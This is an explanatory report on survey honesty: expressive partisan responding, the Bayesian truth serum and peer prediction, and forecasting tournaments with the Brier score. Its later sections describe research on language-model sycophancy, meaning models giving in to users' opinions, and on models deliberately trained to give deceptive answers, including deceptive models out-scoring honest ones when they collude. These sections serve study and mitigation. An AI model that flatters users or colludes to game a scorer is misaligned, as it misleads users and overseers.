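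The 80% figure depends on how the researchers scored "don't know". They placed it at the same point on the scale for both parties, so every such answer counted as complete agreement. If 48% of answers move to that point and the rest stay as divided as before, a gap of 5.8% falls to 3.0%, almost exactly the drop that occurred. The people who still gave an answer were therefore about as divided as people paid only for correct answers. The payment mainly showed how many people thought they were guessing, which matters because a pollster would otherwise have recorded those guesses as beliefs.

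Prior and colleagues asked ten questions about the economy in two national surveys, in 2004 and 2008. They measured bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in the direction that suited the respondent's party, minus the percentage that were wrong in the opposite direction. Bias was 11.5 points when respondents weren't paid and 6.1 points when they earned $1 or $2 per correct answer. It fell mostly because people got more answers right. Payments and appeals for accuracy made no difference among people who knew little about politics and the most difference among those who knew a lot. We would expect this if knowledgeable partisans had been holding back what they knew.

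Shen and colleagues reach a different conclusion, that most of the inflation comes from people who don't know the answer. In 2017 they asked Americans about nine disputed claims, including where Barack Obama was born. With questions written like those in commercial polls, people were 35 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the truth suited their party. When the researchers offered a "don't know" option and discouraged guessing, the gap fell to between 21 and 22 points, about 40% smaller, without any payment for accuracy. Counting only correct answers that people were confident about roughly halved it again. (Some of this is arithmetic, because stricter scoring gives both parties fewer correct answers and leaves less room for a gap.)

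The two findings are compatible because each method detects the kind of expressive responding it can change. Payment for correct answers can only bring out knowledge that people have, and a "don't know" option mainly affects people who lack it.

### Ways to tell lying from guessing

If the gap shrinks when people are paid for correct answers, that doesn't show anyone was lying, because money can also make people think harder or tempt them to look up the answer. To discourage and detect lookups, researchers set time limits and add obscure questions that hardly anyone could answer without help. Bullock and colleagues asked, among other things, what year Bangladesh became independent, and found little sign of cheating.

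In 2018, Khanna and Sood tried to separate lying from careless thinking by telling people about the payment only after they had read the question. By then, respondents may already have formed their beliefs, so a change in their answers is more likely to come from honesty than from effort. The method separates the two reliably only once per survey, because people expect payment after the first question.

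A harder problem arises when people dispute the correct answer. Someone who believes that official statistics are false can earn the money only by stating what she thinks the researcher believes. Payment then rewards her for pleasing an audience, the researcher, and encourages the dishonesty it was supposed to remove. One proposal for questions with no agreed answer is the Bayesian truth serum, which scores people's answers against each other.

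Researchers can also ask people to be honest. A request doesn't give people a reason to look up answers or guess what the researcher thinks, so changes in their answers are easier to interpret. But people can ignore the request. In Prior and colleagues' 2008 survey, a message in red asking people to answer as accurately as they could reduced bias from 9.9 to 3.4 points, about as much as payment did. A similar appeal in Bullock and colleagues' first experiment had no significant effect.

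List experiments deal with social pressure by hiding each person's answer. In Graham and Yair (2022), *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, some participants saw four statements about the 2020 presidential election, such as "I voted in the election", and reported only how many they agreed with. Others saw the same four plus a fifth, that Joe Biden won only because of voter fraud. The average count was 1.173 for the short list and 1.455 for the long one. The difference of 0.28 implies that about 28% of people agreed with the fifth statement.

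Researchers first used list experiments to study embarrassing subjects such as illegal behaviour. The method protects respondents from other people's disapproval, but it does little about the private satisfaction of supporting their party. It is also imprecise, because the answers to the other statements add noise. No list experiment on partisan beliefs in the United States has yet found clear evidence of expressive responding. Fear of disapproval may not drive these answers, or the method may be too noisy to detect its effect.

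People sometimes answer the question they wish a survey had asked. A diner who liked the food but hated the service may give the food a low mark if the survey asks only about food. Researchers can test for this by asking about the service first. In political surveys, the results of this test vary, perhaps because the extra question has to match the exact feeling people want to express.

The clearest evidence of misreporting comes from a question that hardly anyone could get wrong by accident. Donald Trump claimed that his 2017 inauguration drew a larger crowd than Barack Obama's in 2009. Schaffner and Luks (2018), in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, showed people a photograph of each crowd and asked which showed more people. About 15% of Republicans chose the photograph with the smaller crowd, compared with 4% of Democrats. A Good Authority article about the survey points out that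 anyone who looked at the pictures would see the answer, so biased memory or a partisan news diet can't explain the difference. Ross and Levy repeated the study in 2023 and found a weaker version of the same pattern.

If the Democrats' 4% represents ordinary carelessness, about 11% of Republicans misreported what they saw. Another 85% gave the answer that embarrassed their president, though they got no reward for it. The method is hard to use more widely because few political falsehoods can be refuted by a pair of photographs.

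Researchers can also check survey answers against official records. During the 2020 campaign, Republican politicians attacked voting by post. Shino, Smith and Uribe asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted and compared the answers with the state's records. A sizeable share of Republicans who usually voted by post said they usually voted in person. Some may have misremembered, but that is unlikely for people who had voted the same way in each of the last four elections. Records can show what people did, but seldom what they believe about the economy or a rival party.

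### Why the estimates differ

Pooled data from 44 American studies, with about 250,000 answers from 71,000 people, show a smaller average effect than the early experiments did. The partisan gap was about 19% of the scale in the control groups and 14% in the groups given a treatment meant to reduce expressive responding. By contrast, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn’t Cheap*, found that paying people for accuracy removed about 70% of the partisan gap in inflation forecasts.

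| Evidence | What the gap measures | Without treatment | With treatment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues, 2008 | Party difference, % of scale | 11.8 | 5.3 | 55% |
| Bullock and colleagues, 2012 | Party difference, % of scale | 14.5 | 5.8 | 60% |
| The same, "don't know" also paid | Party difference, % of scale | 14.5 | 2.8 | 80% |
| Prior and colleagues, 2004 and 2008 | Errors that suit one's party minus errors that don't, points | 11.5 | 6.1 | 47% |
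| 44 studies pooled, all treatments | Party difference, % of scale | 19 | 14 | 25% |
| Rholes and Wabitsch, September 2024 | Distance between the parties' forecasts, points of inflation | 8.6 | 2.2 | 75% |
| Rholes and Wabitsch, March 2025 | Distance between the parties' forecasts, points of inflation | 18.2 | 6.1 | 66% |

The studies disagree less when the reduction in the gap is measured in points instead of as a percentage. Paying for correct answers reduced the gap by 6.5 and 8.7 points in Bullock and colleagues' experiments and by 5.4 points in Prior and colleagues'. In the pooled data, payment alone reduced it by about 6 points. The early percentages are large mainly because the early gaps were small.

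The pooled average also includes weak treatments. Requests for honesty reduced the gap by only about 2 points on average, and list experiments had no detectable effect. Payment alone reduced the gap by about a third.

Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, object that the questions in the early experiments were mostly about matters few partisans were arguing over, such as how much the government spends on interest. They find that payment tends to have less effect, and sometimes none, on questions where the parties strongly disagree. When Bullock and colleagues asked a separate sample about unemployment during Obama's first term, the partisan gap was 36.6% of the scale without payment and 23.4% with it, a reduction of only about a third. Prior and colleagues found that their payments and appeals worked about half as well when the questions mentioned President Bush by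 name, although that difference could be due to chance.

Rholes and Wabitsch instead asked people to forecast inflation over the next year. They collected about 2,000 responses in two surveys, one before the 2024 presidential election and one after Trump had taken office. Everyone received $2 immediately. A year later, people in the flat group would get another $4, and people in the accuracy group would get up to $10, depending on how close their forecast had been. The researchers set the amounts so that average earnings would be similar between the groups.

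Among respondents who weren't paid for accuracy, supporters of the party out of power expected much higher inflation. Under Biden, Republicans' average forecast was 7.3% and Democrats' was 2.1%. Under Trump, Democrats' average rose to 14.9%, while Republicans on average expected prices to fall by 1.6%. Among respondents who were paid for accuracy, the averages under Trump were 6.3% for Democrats and −0.6% for Republicans.

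Those averages owe a lot to extreme answers. In the March 2025 survey, the median Democrat without payment for accuracy expected inflation of 5.0% and the median Republican 1.8%. With it, the medians were 4.0% and 2.0%. The gap between typical members of the two parties therefore shrank by about 38%, compared with 58% for the gap between the averages. The 66% in the table comes from a measure of how far one would have to move one party's forecasts, on average, to make them match the other's. This measure also gives extreme answers a lot of weight. (In September 2024 the medians were only one point apart to begin with, and payment almost closed the gap.)

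Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most of the partisan gap to "cheap talk", meaning that people report beliefs they don't hold because they lose nothing by it. But paying for accuracy also improves the answers of people who would otherwise type 50% without thinking. In September 2024 payment reduced the average forecast from 8.4% to 3.4% among independents, who have no party to support. It also reduced disagreement within the parties. Carelessness is therefore probably part of the explanation. It can't be all of it, because the same payments had their largest effect on Republicans under Biden and on Democrats under Trump, and there is no reason for carelessness to switch parties when the presidency does.

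Such effects may be larger for forecasts than for facts. Some respondents know last month's unemployment rate, and the rest could look it up, but nobody knows next year's inflation. A forecaster has to form an opinion on the spot, and her feelings about the president can easily influence it. So we can't assume that a 70% reduction for inflation forecasts would also hold for, say, beliefs about where Obama was born.

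The pooled data are less helpful in deciding between misreporting and biased inference. Both explanations suggest that strong partisans should be more affected, because they have more loyalty to express, and that educated people should be too, because they know better which answers help their party. The data supported neither prediction. Prior and colleagues' result for political knowledge suggests otherwise, but they measured knowledge directly, and years of schooling are a rough substitute for it.

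### False answers that people mean

After the 2020 presidential election, most Republicans told pollsters that Biden had won through fraud. Some commentators suspected that many of them were only expressing support for Trump. Graham and Yair tested this with several methods and found very little evidence for it.

Asking people to set their feelings aside and report what they believed to be true did not change Republicans' answers. A stronger version, which added that researchers sometimes find people choosing answers they don't really believe, did not change them either. When asked directly, 55.0% of Republicans agreed that Biden had won only because of fraud. The list experiment's estimate was 52.7%, a difference well within that estimate's margin of error. Republicans also gave the same answers when the researchers first let them say that electing Biden was the wrong decision.

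Graham and Yair let people bet on events. Paying for correct answers would not have worked, because believers would have expected the researchers to be wrong about which answers were correct. In late November 2020, 26.6% of Republicans predicted that Trump would be president on 21 January. The researchers then offered everyone a free ticket for a $100 draw and let them choose whether it could win only if Trump was president on that day or only if Biden was. Only 20.9% of Republicans chose the Trump ticket, so about a fifth of those who had predicted a Trump presidency apparently didn't think it was the more likely outcome.

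In July 2021, rumours circulated that new evidence of fraud would return Trump to office by the end of August. Among Republicans, 14.9% predicted this when no money was at stake, and 14.5% did so when the right choice could win them $500.

A bet like this tests belief in fraud only through a related prediction, and someone could think the election was stolen without expecting a court to reverse it. It also can't distinguish someone who is 60% sure from someone who is 99% sure, since both choose the same ticket. Graham and Yair asked about confidence separately and found that about half of the people who endorsed the fraud claim were confident of it. The others thought it was probably true. Their answers were sincere, but a headline saying that most Republicans believe the election was stolen would make them sound more certain than they were.

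People who lie in surveys to support their party should also be willing to endorse a newly invented smear against the other side. For *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle* (2025), Garrett, Bond and Nisbet invented plausible falsehoods about each party and asked the same people about them in eight surveys during and after the 2020 campaign. Most people said they had neither seen nor believed the falsehoods that suited their party. Partisan bias grew as election day approached and faded soon afterwards, so a single survey taken in the last week of a campaign could exaggerate it.

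Paying for correct answers also doesn't change where partisans look for information. In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, Peterson and Iyengar (2021) let people search for information before they answered questions on subjects such as climate change and gun sales. Payment reduced the partisan gap by about a third but had no effect on which sources people chose, and Democrats and Republicans still preferred different ones. If people think the outlets they agree with are the most accurate, as Gentzkow and Shapiro's reputation model predicts, someone who wants the money will still consult the source she trusts and give the same answer.

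In July 2020 Peterson and Iyengar asked similar questions about COVID-19 for *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, and this time wrong answers cost participants money. The gaps between the parties persisted. The pooled data show little expressive responding about the pandemic.

Malka and Adelman doubt that it would matter much if more of these answers were insincere. In their view, people's political behaviour follows from their loyalties, and they mostly use factual claims as justifications, which they can replace when one becomes hard to defend. A voter who admits for a dollar that unemployment fell may decide that the president deserves no credit for it, and vote as she always would have. On this view, Prior and colleagues' "good news for democracy" is premature, because a voter may never act on the facts she keeps to herself. This is a strong objection to inferring votes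 from private beliefs. But those beliefs still matter, because a person who knows that a claim is false is in a different position from one who believes it, even if both vote the same way.

Bullock and colleagues' formula shows how payment affects a sincere believer. If she thinks her party's answer has an 80% chance of being right, the threshold (1 + I)(1 − 2p) is negative, so she gives that answer even if she takes no pleasure in it. A payment of 1 lowers the threshold from −0.6 to −1.2. If her belief is false, the payment gives her another reason to report it. To correct her answer, a source she is willing to believe would have to give her evidence that changes p.

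## Paying for honest answers when nobody can check them

Payment for correct answers works only if someone can find out which answers are correct. Lehmann lists cases where nobody can, or where the answer comes too late. Patients in a drug trial report side effects that only they can feel. Experts predict the effects of policies that the government then rejects. Forecasters predict events so distant that the promise of payment hardly motivates them. Sometimes the event being predicted would prevent the payment. If a firm asks its staff how likely it is to go bankrupt next quarter and pays them afterwards, they do best to answer zero, because a bankrupt firm won't pay anyone.

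Researchers can instead compare people's answers with each other. The simplest scheme rewards two people when their answers match, as in a 2004 computer game where two players label the same picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species. The scheme therefore rewards answers that suit an audience, which here is the other player.

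### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method under which an unpopular answer can earn more than a popular one. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of respondents will choose each option. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted.

Suppose researchers ask patients whether a new drug made them drowsy. Everyone predicted that 20% would say yes, but 30% do. "Yes" earns ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41 and "no" earns ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13, although most people said no.

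In general, if a share xₖ of respondents choose answer k, everyone who chose it gets

information score = ln(xₖ / ȳₖ)

where ȳₖ is the average share that respondents predicted for that answer. (The average is a geometric mean, which multiplies n predictions together and takes the nth root.)

The second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. A respondent who predicted a share yⱼ for each answer j gets

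prediction score = Σⱼ xⱼ ln(yⱼ / xⱼ)

This part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. The patients who predicted 20% get 0.3 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.7 × ln(0.8/0.7) = −0.03. Adding the two parts gives 0.38 for a yes and −0.16 for a no. Since 30% of patients said yes and 70% said no, these totals average zero. They always do when the two parts have equal weight, so the serum only moves money from some respondents to others.

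### Why honesty can be the best answer

Suppose all the patients know that the drug makes either 20% or 60% of people drowsy, and think the two figures equally likely. A patient who felt drowsy has some evidence for the higher figure. By Bayes' rule she gives it a 75% chance, so she expects 50% of patients to say yes. A patient who stayed alert gives it a 33% chance and expects 33% to say yes.

The drowsy patient knows that alert patients will predict fewer yeses than she does, and that this will pull the average prediction down. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than predicted. By the same reasoning, the alert patient expects "no" to be. If everyone else is honest and the group is large, their expected information scores are:

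| | Says yes | Says no |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsy patient | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Alert patient | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Honesty is an equilibrium here, meaning nobody gains by lying as long as the others are honest. The Brier score in the economist's tournament gives a stronger guarantee, because it favours honesty whatever the other forecasters do. Lehmann therefore advises against schemes like the serum wherever someone can check the answers.

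The argument also assumes that patients start with the same beliefs about the drug and differ only in what they felt. A patient whose sister has taken the drug for years doesn't fit that assumption. Lehmann notes that published data often show people starting from very different beliefs. He describes a survey of energy experts in which predictions that oil prices in Australia would rise by 11–25%, or by 51% or more, earned high scores, but a prediction of 26–50% earned a negative one. A forecast can't be worse than both a lower and a higher one, so at least one of the assumptions must have been wrong.

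### How a group can cheat

Honesty is one of several equilibria. If every patient says no and predicts that everyone will say no, they all score zero, which is also what honest patients average. If they all report the opposite of what they felt and predict accordingly, each earns exactly what she would have earned by answering honestly, because the score depends only on the statistical pattern of the answers, and swapping the labels doesn't change that pattern.

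Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, needs only one question and as few as three respondents, but the group can cheat more profitably. For example, a journal editor might know that 20% of submissions are good, and that reviewers like 80% of good papers and 20% of bad ones. If a reviewer says she liked a paper, the editor calculates a 50% chance that a second reviewer will like it too, compared with 24% if she says she didn't. He scores this forecast against what the second reviewer says. An honest report produces the forecast she would have made herself, so honesty is again an equilibrium.

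With a Brier score, the average penalty would be 0.20 for honest reviewers but only 0.06 if they agreed to reject every paper. The editor also has to know how common good papers are and how reviewers judge them. The Bayesian truth serum instead infers this from people's predictions.

Later designs make honesty the equilibrium that pays the most, but they usually require each person to answer several questions. Lehmann concludes that no design is fully resistant to collusion.

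### Tests on people

Gao and colleagues tested peer prediction in 2014 with a repeated game for online workers. The players could see what each combination of reports would pay, and they soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than honest ones. Players who received a flat reward told the truth more often. Cheating was unusually easy because players had many rounds and only two possible reports. Telling the truth also took no effort, which favoured the flat reward.

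Most tests of the truth serum don't explain the score to participants, because it is hard to follow. Researchers instead tell them that honest answers will earn the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and compares it to an older technique in which psychologists told people that a machine could detect their lies. The promise isn't strictly true, since it depends on everyone else being honest. Such a study mainly measures the effect of the promise, and would get the same result if the researchers never calculated a score.

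The promise tends to make people somewhat more honest. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which brand names, scientific terms and other items they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist. People who heard the promise claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than people given a flat reward. When the researchers also paid for every item a participant claimed to recognise, the promise removed almost all of the resulting exaggeration.

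Weaver and Prelec also asked people how much of their earnings they would give to charity. People offered 77% when the question was hypothetical, and 47% when it was hypothetical but came with the promise. Those who really had to pay gave 44%. Barrage and Lee (2010) found a weaker effect when students voted on whether their group should donate. When the donation was real, 40% voted yes, compared with 81% when it was hypothetical and 66% when it was hypothetical and they had heard the promise. Warning students that people tend to exaggerate their generosity worked as well as the promise.

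In the serum's best-known application, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) asked psychologists whether they had engaged in ten questionable research practices. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers paid charities on the respondents' behalf. They told some respondents that the score rewarded truthful answers and gave them a link to Prelec's paper. This group admitted to slightly more of the practices and was probably being more honest, since few people would confess to misconduct they hadn't committed.

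Lehmann objects that the serum's guarantee could not have applied to the survey. The serum rewards honesty only if the other respondents are honest, but the survey's designers expected some to lie, since they also included a question about what share of psychologists who had used a practice would admit it. The guarantee also requires that a psychologist base her estimate of how common a practice is only on her own conduct, but she may have watched her colleagues.

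Other results are weak or contradictory. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) found that the promise did not change how people described their health, well-being or language skills, though it made them slightly less likely to accept a preselected answer. Schoenegger (2023) found that the promise changed answers to four of seven philosophical questions, but a follow-up with different questions found no effect.

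There is less evidence that the scores themselves work. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants heard no promise and saw only their score after each question. They claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests they learned from the scores.

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2022) explained the payments in full and never mentioned honesty. Participants guessed which of two boxes of marbles was the right one, and could first do an unpaid task to draw a marble from that box. One group's earnings depended on how others answered, through a betting scheme related to the serum. This group did the task more often than people on a flat reward, but less often than people paid for guessing correctly. Paying people based on how their answers compare with others' can therefore motivate them to gather information, though not as well as paying them for correct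 answers.

### Training language models with the serum

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so developers can ask it the same question many times and treat the responses as answers from a group of respondents. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this to make a model less likely to give in to its users. They prepared 1,000 true-or-false questions, each paired with a user's stated opinion, and kept 100 for testing. For each training question, a small model, SmolLM3-3B, produced 64 responses, each containing an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true". Without using the correct answers, the researchers scored the responses with the serum and trained the model to make high-scoring ones more likely.

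The idea is that honest responses resemble the patients' reports. Each reflects what the model concluded on that attempt, so it carries some information about the model's other attempts, while a response that just repeats the user's opinion carries none. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under assumptions like those about the patients, the honest response earns more on average in a large enough group, but they don't prove that training will make the model more honest.

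The result also depends on the model's predictions. Suppose that 40 of the 64 responses give in to a user who insists on "false", but the model predicted that only 30% would. "False" then earns ln(0.625/0.3) = 0.73, and training rewards giving in until the predictions rise to match the responses. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore expected sycophancy to rise early in training before it fell, and it did in four of five runs.

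They tested the model by asking each question with and without the user's opinion. The opinion changed 23% of the model's answers before training with the serum and 4% after. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% when the model saw the opinion, and fell by 2 points, or two questions, when it didn't. When they rewarded correct answers instead, the opinion still changed 5% of answers, so the serum did about as well without an answer key. Training the model to imitate correct answers cut this to 1% and took about an eightieth of the computing power, so the serum makes most sense where correct answers are scarce.

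It worked less well on other models. On the same test, one of the four others improved clearly under one of two sets of instructions. The other three barely changed, one of which had changed only 10% of its answers to begin with. In longer conversations, all five models held their position for longer after training, but the improvement was statistically significant for only three.

Mytsyk and colleagues also tried other scores, and the results make the equilibrium argument hard to believe. The Robust Bayesian Truth Serum makes honesty an equilibrium even in groups of three, but the share of changed answers rose by 11 points after training with it. The Peer Truth Serum, which has a weaker guarantee and requires no predictions, reduced the share by 15 points. It rewards a response for matching another one, and the reward is larger if the answer has been rare in the past. The researchers suspect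 that this extra reward for rare answers is what reduces sycophancy. They add that the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum also gives a noisier reward, which might explain the difference.

Rewarding the model only for its predictions also worked, reducing changed answers by 14 points, even though that reward doesn't depend on the answer. The researchers can't explain this, but one of their guesses is that the instructions mattered, because they told the model that it would earn more for answers that were more common than expected. If so, telling the model about the reward caused part of the improvement, as the promise did in the experiments on people. Rewarding only the information score failed badly, because the model ended up giving the same answer to almost everything. The researchers trained each version once and tested it on 100 questions, so small differences between versions may be due to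 chance.

### Rewarding answers that help predict others

Peer prediction can also score long written answers. In a talk on their method, Qiu, Carroll and Allen explained the idea with a puzzle: how many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3? Most people say three, but the answer is four. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say three, while someone who believes it is three is unlikely to predict that anyone will say four. Knowledgeable people can therefore predict the less knowledgeable better than the reverse. (The puzzle appeared in the 1982 SAT, a US college entrance exam, and the people who set it had the answer wrong.)

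Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, had several models answer the same question, and used another model, which they call the expert, to estimate how likely each answer was. An answer earns

ln P(other answer | this answer) − ln P(other answer)

where P is the expert's estimate. If reading one answer raises the expert's estimate for another from 10% to 30%, the first answer earns ln 3 = 1.10. An honest and informative answer should help the expert more than a misleading one.

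To test this, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert was a sixtieth of the model's size. Training on direct judgments from that expert, or even from one with 7 billion parameters, restored less. Training on the scores changed undamaged models very little, so it apparently recovered knowledge already in the model rather than adding more.

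Collusion remains a problem. Three of the four models that supplied the training answers were honest, but in a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers received higher rewards than honest ones when at least half of the models were deceptive. A much smaller expert did better. Qiu and colleagues think this is because a weak expert relies more on the answers it reads, so a misleading answer reduces its author's reward more.

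The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy.

### When the respondents share an error

A crowd can sometimes correct its own mistake. Most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 80% say yes and predict that 95% of people will agree with them. The other 20% know the answer but expect most people to get it wrong, so they predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction is 92% yes and 8% no, but 20% said no. In 2017 Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which here is "no", the correct answer.

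This works because some people know the truth and expect the others to be wrong. A language model's responses all come from the same network, so there may be no such minority among them. If the model has learned that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, 95% of its responses might be "Philadelphia" when it had predicted 90%. Under the truth serum, "Philadelphia" would score ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.05 and "Harrisburg" would score ln(0.05/0.10) = −0.69, so training on these scores would strengthen the mistake.

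Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward would preserve a model's false beliefs, so in this report's terms it rewards honesty rather than truthfulness. This hardly mattered in their experiment, because the model was usually right when the user didn't offer an opinion. After training, its accuracy was 93% when the user did offer one. The user's opinion changed only 4 of its 100 answers, so its accuracy without that pressure must have been between 89% and 97%.

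In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether true answers can be identified by looking for agreement or for answers that are more common than predicted. They asked five open models yes-or-no questions, repeating each question 25 times per model at each of two levels of randomness, and combined the answers in five ways, including majority vote and Prelec's 2017 rule. No method was consistently more accurate than a single answer. On 100 questions about events after the models' training, every method did about as well as a coin toss.

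On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the surprise rule pointed the wrong way. Choosing the answer it rejected was right 80% of the time. That is a small and unusual sample, since the exam's makers had left out questions that earlier models could answer. (One sentence in the paper's appendix reports large gains from the rule on these questions, but the results listed there for each model, between 8% and 29% correct, contradict it.)

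Using several different models is of limited help because they often make the same mistakes. On a set of mathematics problems, when more than one model was wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also showed models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, yet the choices of some pairs of models were correlated, by as much as 0.35. Shared knowledge can't explain that, so the models must have similar habits of answering. Discussion between models may not help either. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that groups of small models can persuade each other to agree confidently on false claims.

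Agreement among models can still be useful when they make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took 12 solutions to each problem from a single model and used agreement among different models to choose one. On seven sets of test questions, this method did at least as well as the other methods that didn't use the correct answers. On one set of competition problems, it chose as well as anyone could have with an answer key. The paper attributes these results to the models making different mistakes, and finds that shared mistakes limit the gain.

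The form of the question may explain part of the difference. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions the most favourable case for voting, but two models that are both wrong on such a question must agree. Correct solutions to a competition problem lead to the same number, while wrong ones can lead to many different numbers, so agreement is better evidence that an answer is right. Questions about people's opinions of a policy, or how often they break a rule, usually have only a few possible answers. For questions that nobody can easily check, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a later version of the Denisov-Blanch study, suggests treating agreement among models as a possible warning sign, and then looking up evidence or asking a person.

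## Forecasting tournaments: reports scored against outcomes

In autumn 2011, volunteers in a forecasting tournament estimated the chance that Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as prime minister of Italy before 1 January 2012. He resigned in November, and the organisers could then score every estimate. Unlike peer prediction, which tries to score reports without knowing the right answer, a tournament scores them against the outcome, so scoring has to wait until the outcome is known.

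### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and states r. Her Brier penalty is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't, so she expects a penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term depends only on her belief, so nothing she states can change it. The term before it is zero if she states her belief and positive otherwise. If her belief is 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.5 and 0.30 for stating 1.0.

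A simpler rule would score her by the probability she gave to whatever happened. With the same 70% belief, her expected score for reporting r would be 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r, which is highest at r = 1. She would average 0.58 for reporting honestly and 0.70 for claiming certainty. Under this rule, anyone who thinks an event even slightly more likely than not maximizes their expected score by calling it certain. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that the version of this rule for continuous quantities, such as temperature, fails in a similar way.

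The logarithmic score is proper, like the Brier score. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports r therefore expects a penalty of −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r), which is lowest when r = p.

| Stated probability (belief is 0.7) | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty | Expected payment under the simpler rule |
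|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | Infinite | 0.70 |

The two proper scores differ most in how heavily they penalize confident errors. Someone who gives 90% to an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier penalty of 0.81, and someone who gives it 99.9% gets only slightly more, 0.998. The logarithmic penalties are 2.3 and 6.9. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic penalty, which no later success can offset.

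Many other rules are proper too. Once a forecaster states r, she faces one fixed penalty if the event happens and another if it doesn't, so her expected penalty plotted against p is a straight line. Under the Brier score, the line for each r touches the curve p(1 − p) at p = r and lies above it everywhere else, so her expected penalty is lowest when she reports what she believes. Gneiting and Raftery prove that any curve that bends this way produces a proper rule and that, apart from some irregular cases, every proper rule comes from such a curve.

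The Brier score penalizes small lies very little. Stating 0.75 instead of 0.7 adds only 0.0025 to the expected penalty, so even a small audience reward moved the economist's report a little.

### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran the tournament that asked about Berlusconi. Five university-based teams recruited their own forecasters and competed for the best Brier scores on questions the agencies had chosen, such as the price of oil or clashes between China and Japan at sea. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of days and beat the other teams' by 40%.

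*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments that the project also ran on its own forecasters. The project began with 2,246 people in the first year and 1,648 in the second, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and scored them on 199 questions that stayed open for 102 days on average. It chose at random who got training and who worked in a team. The training took about 45 minutes, and in its more effective version people learned to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. Team members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website.

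After the first year, the project put the top 2% of forecasters, 60 people, into five teams of their own and called them superforecasters. The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, by when people made their forecasts. (The project counts the squared error for both the event and its absence, so its published scores are twice as large as these.)

| Second-year forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
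|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, with training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In teams, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In teams, with training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Someone who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25, and untrained people working alone did only slightly better in the first week.

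Tetlock and colleagues estimate that training improved accuracy by about 10%, and working in teams or prediction markets by about another 10%. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters explained roughly 10% of the project's advantage over its rivals. Better statistical methods for combining forecasts added 35% compared with a plain average. These percentages have different baselines, so they can't be added together.

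The statistical methods gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. If several people each say 70% for different reasons, their evidence together justifies more than 70%. One formula the project used, p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), turns 70% into 84%. The result may be more accurate than any individual forecast, but it isn't a report of what anyone believes.

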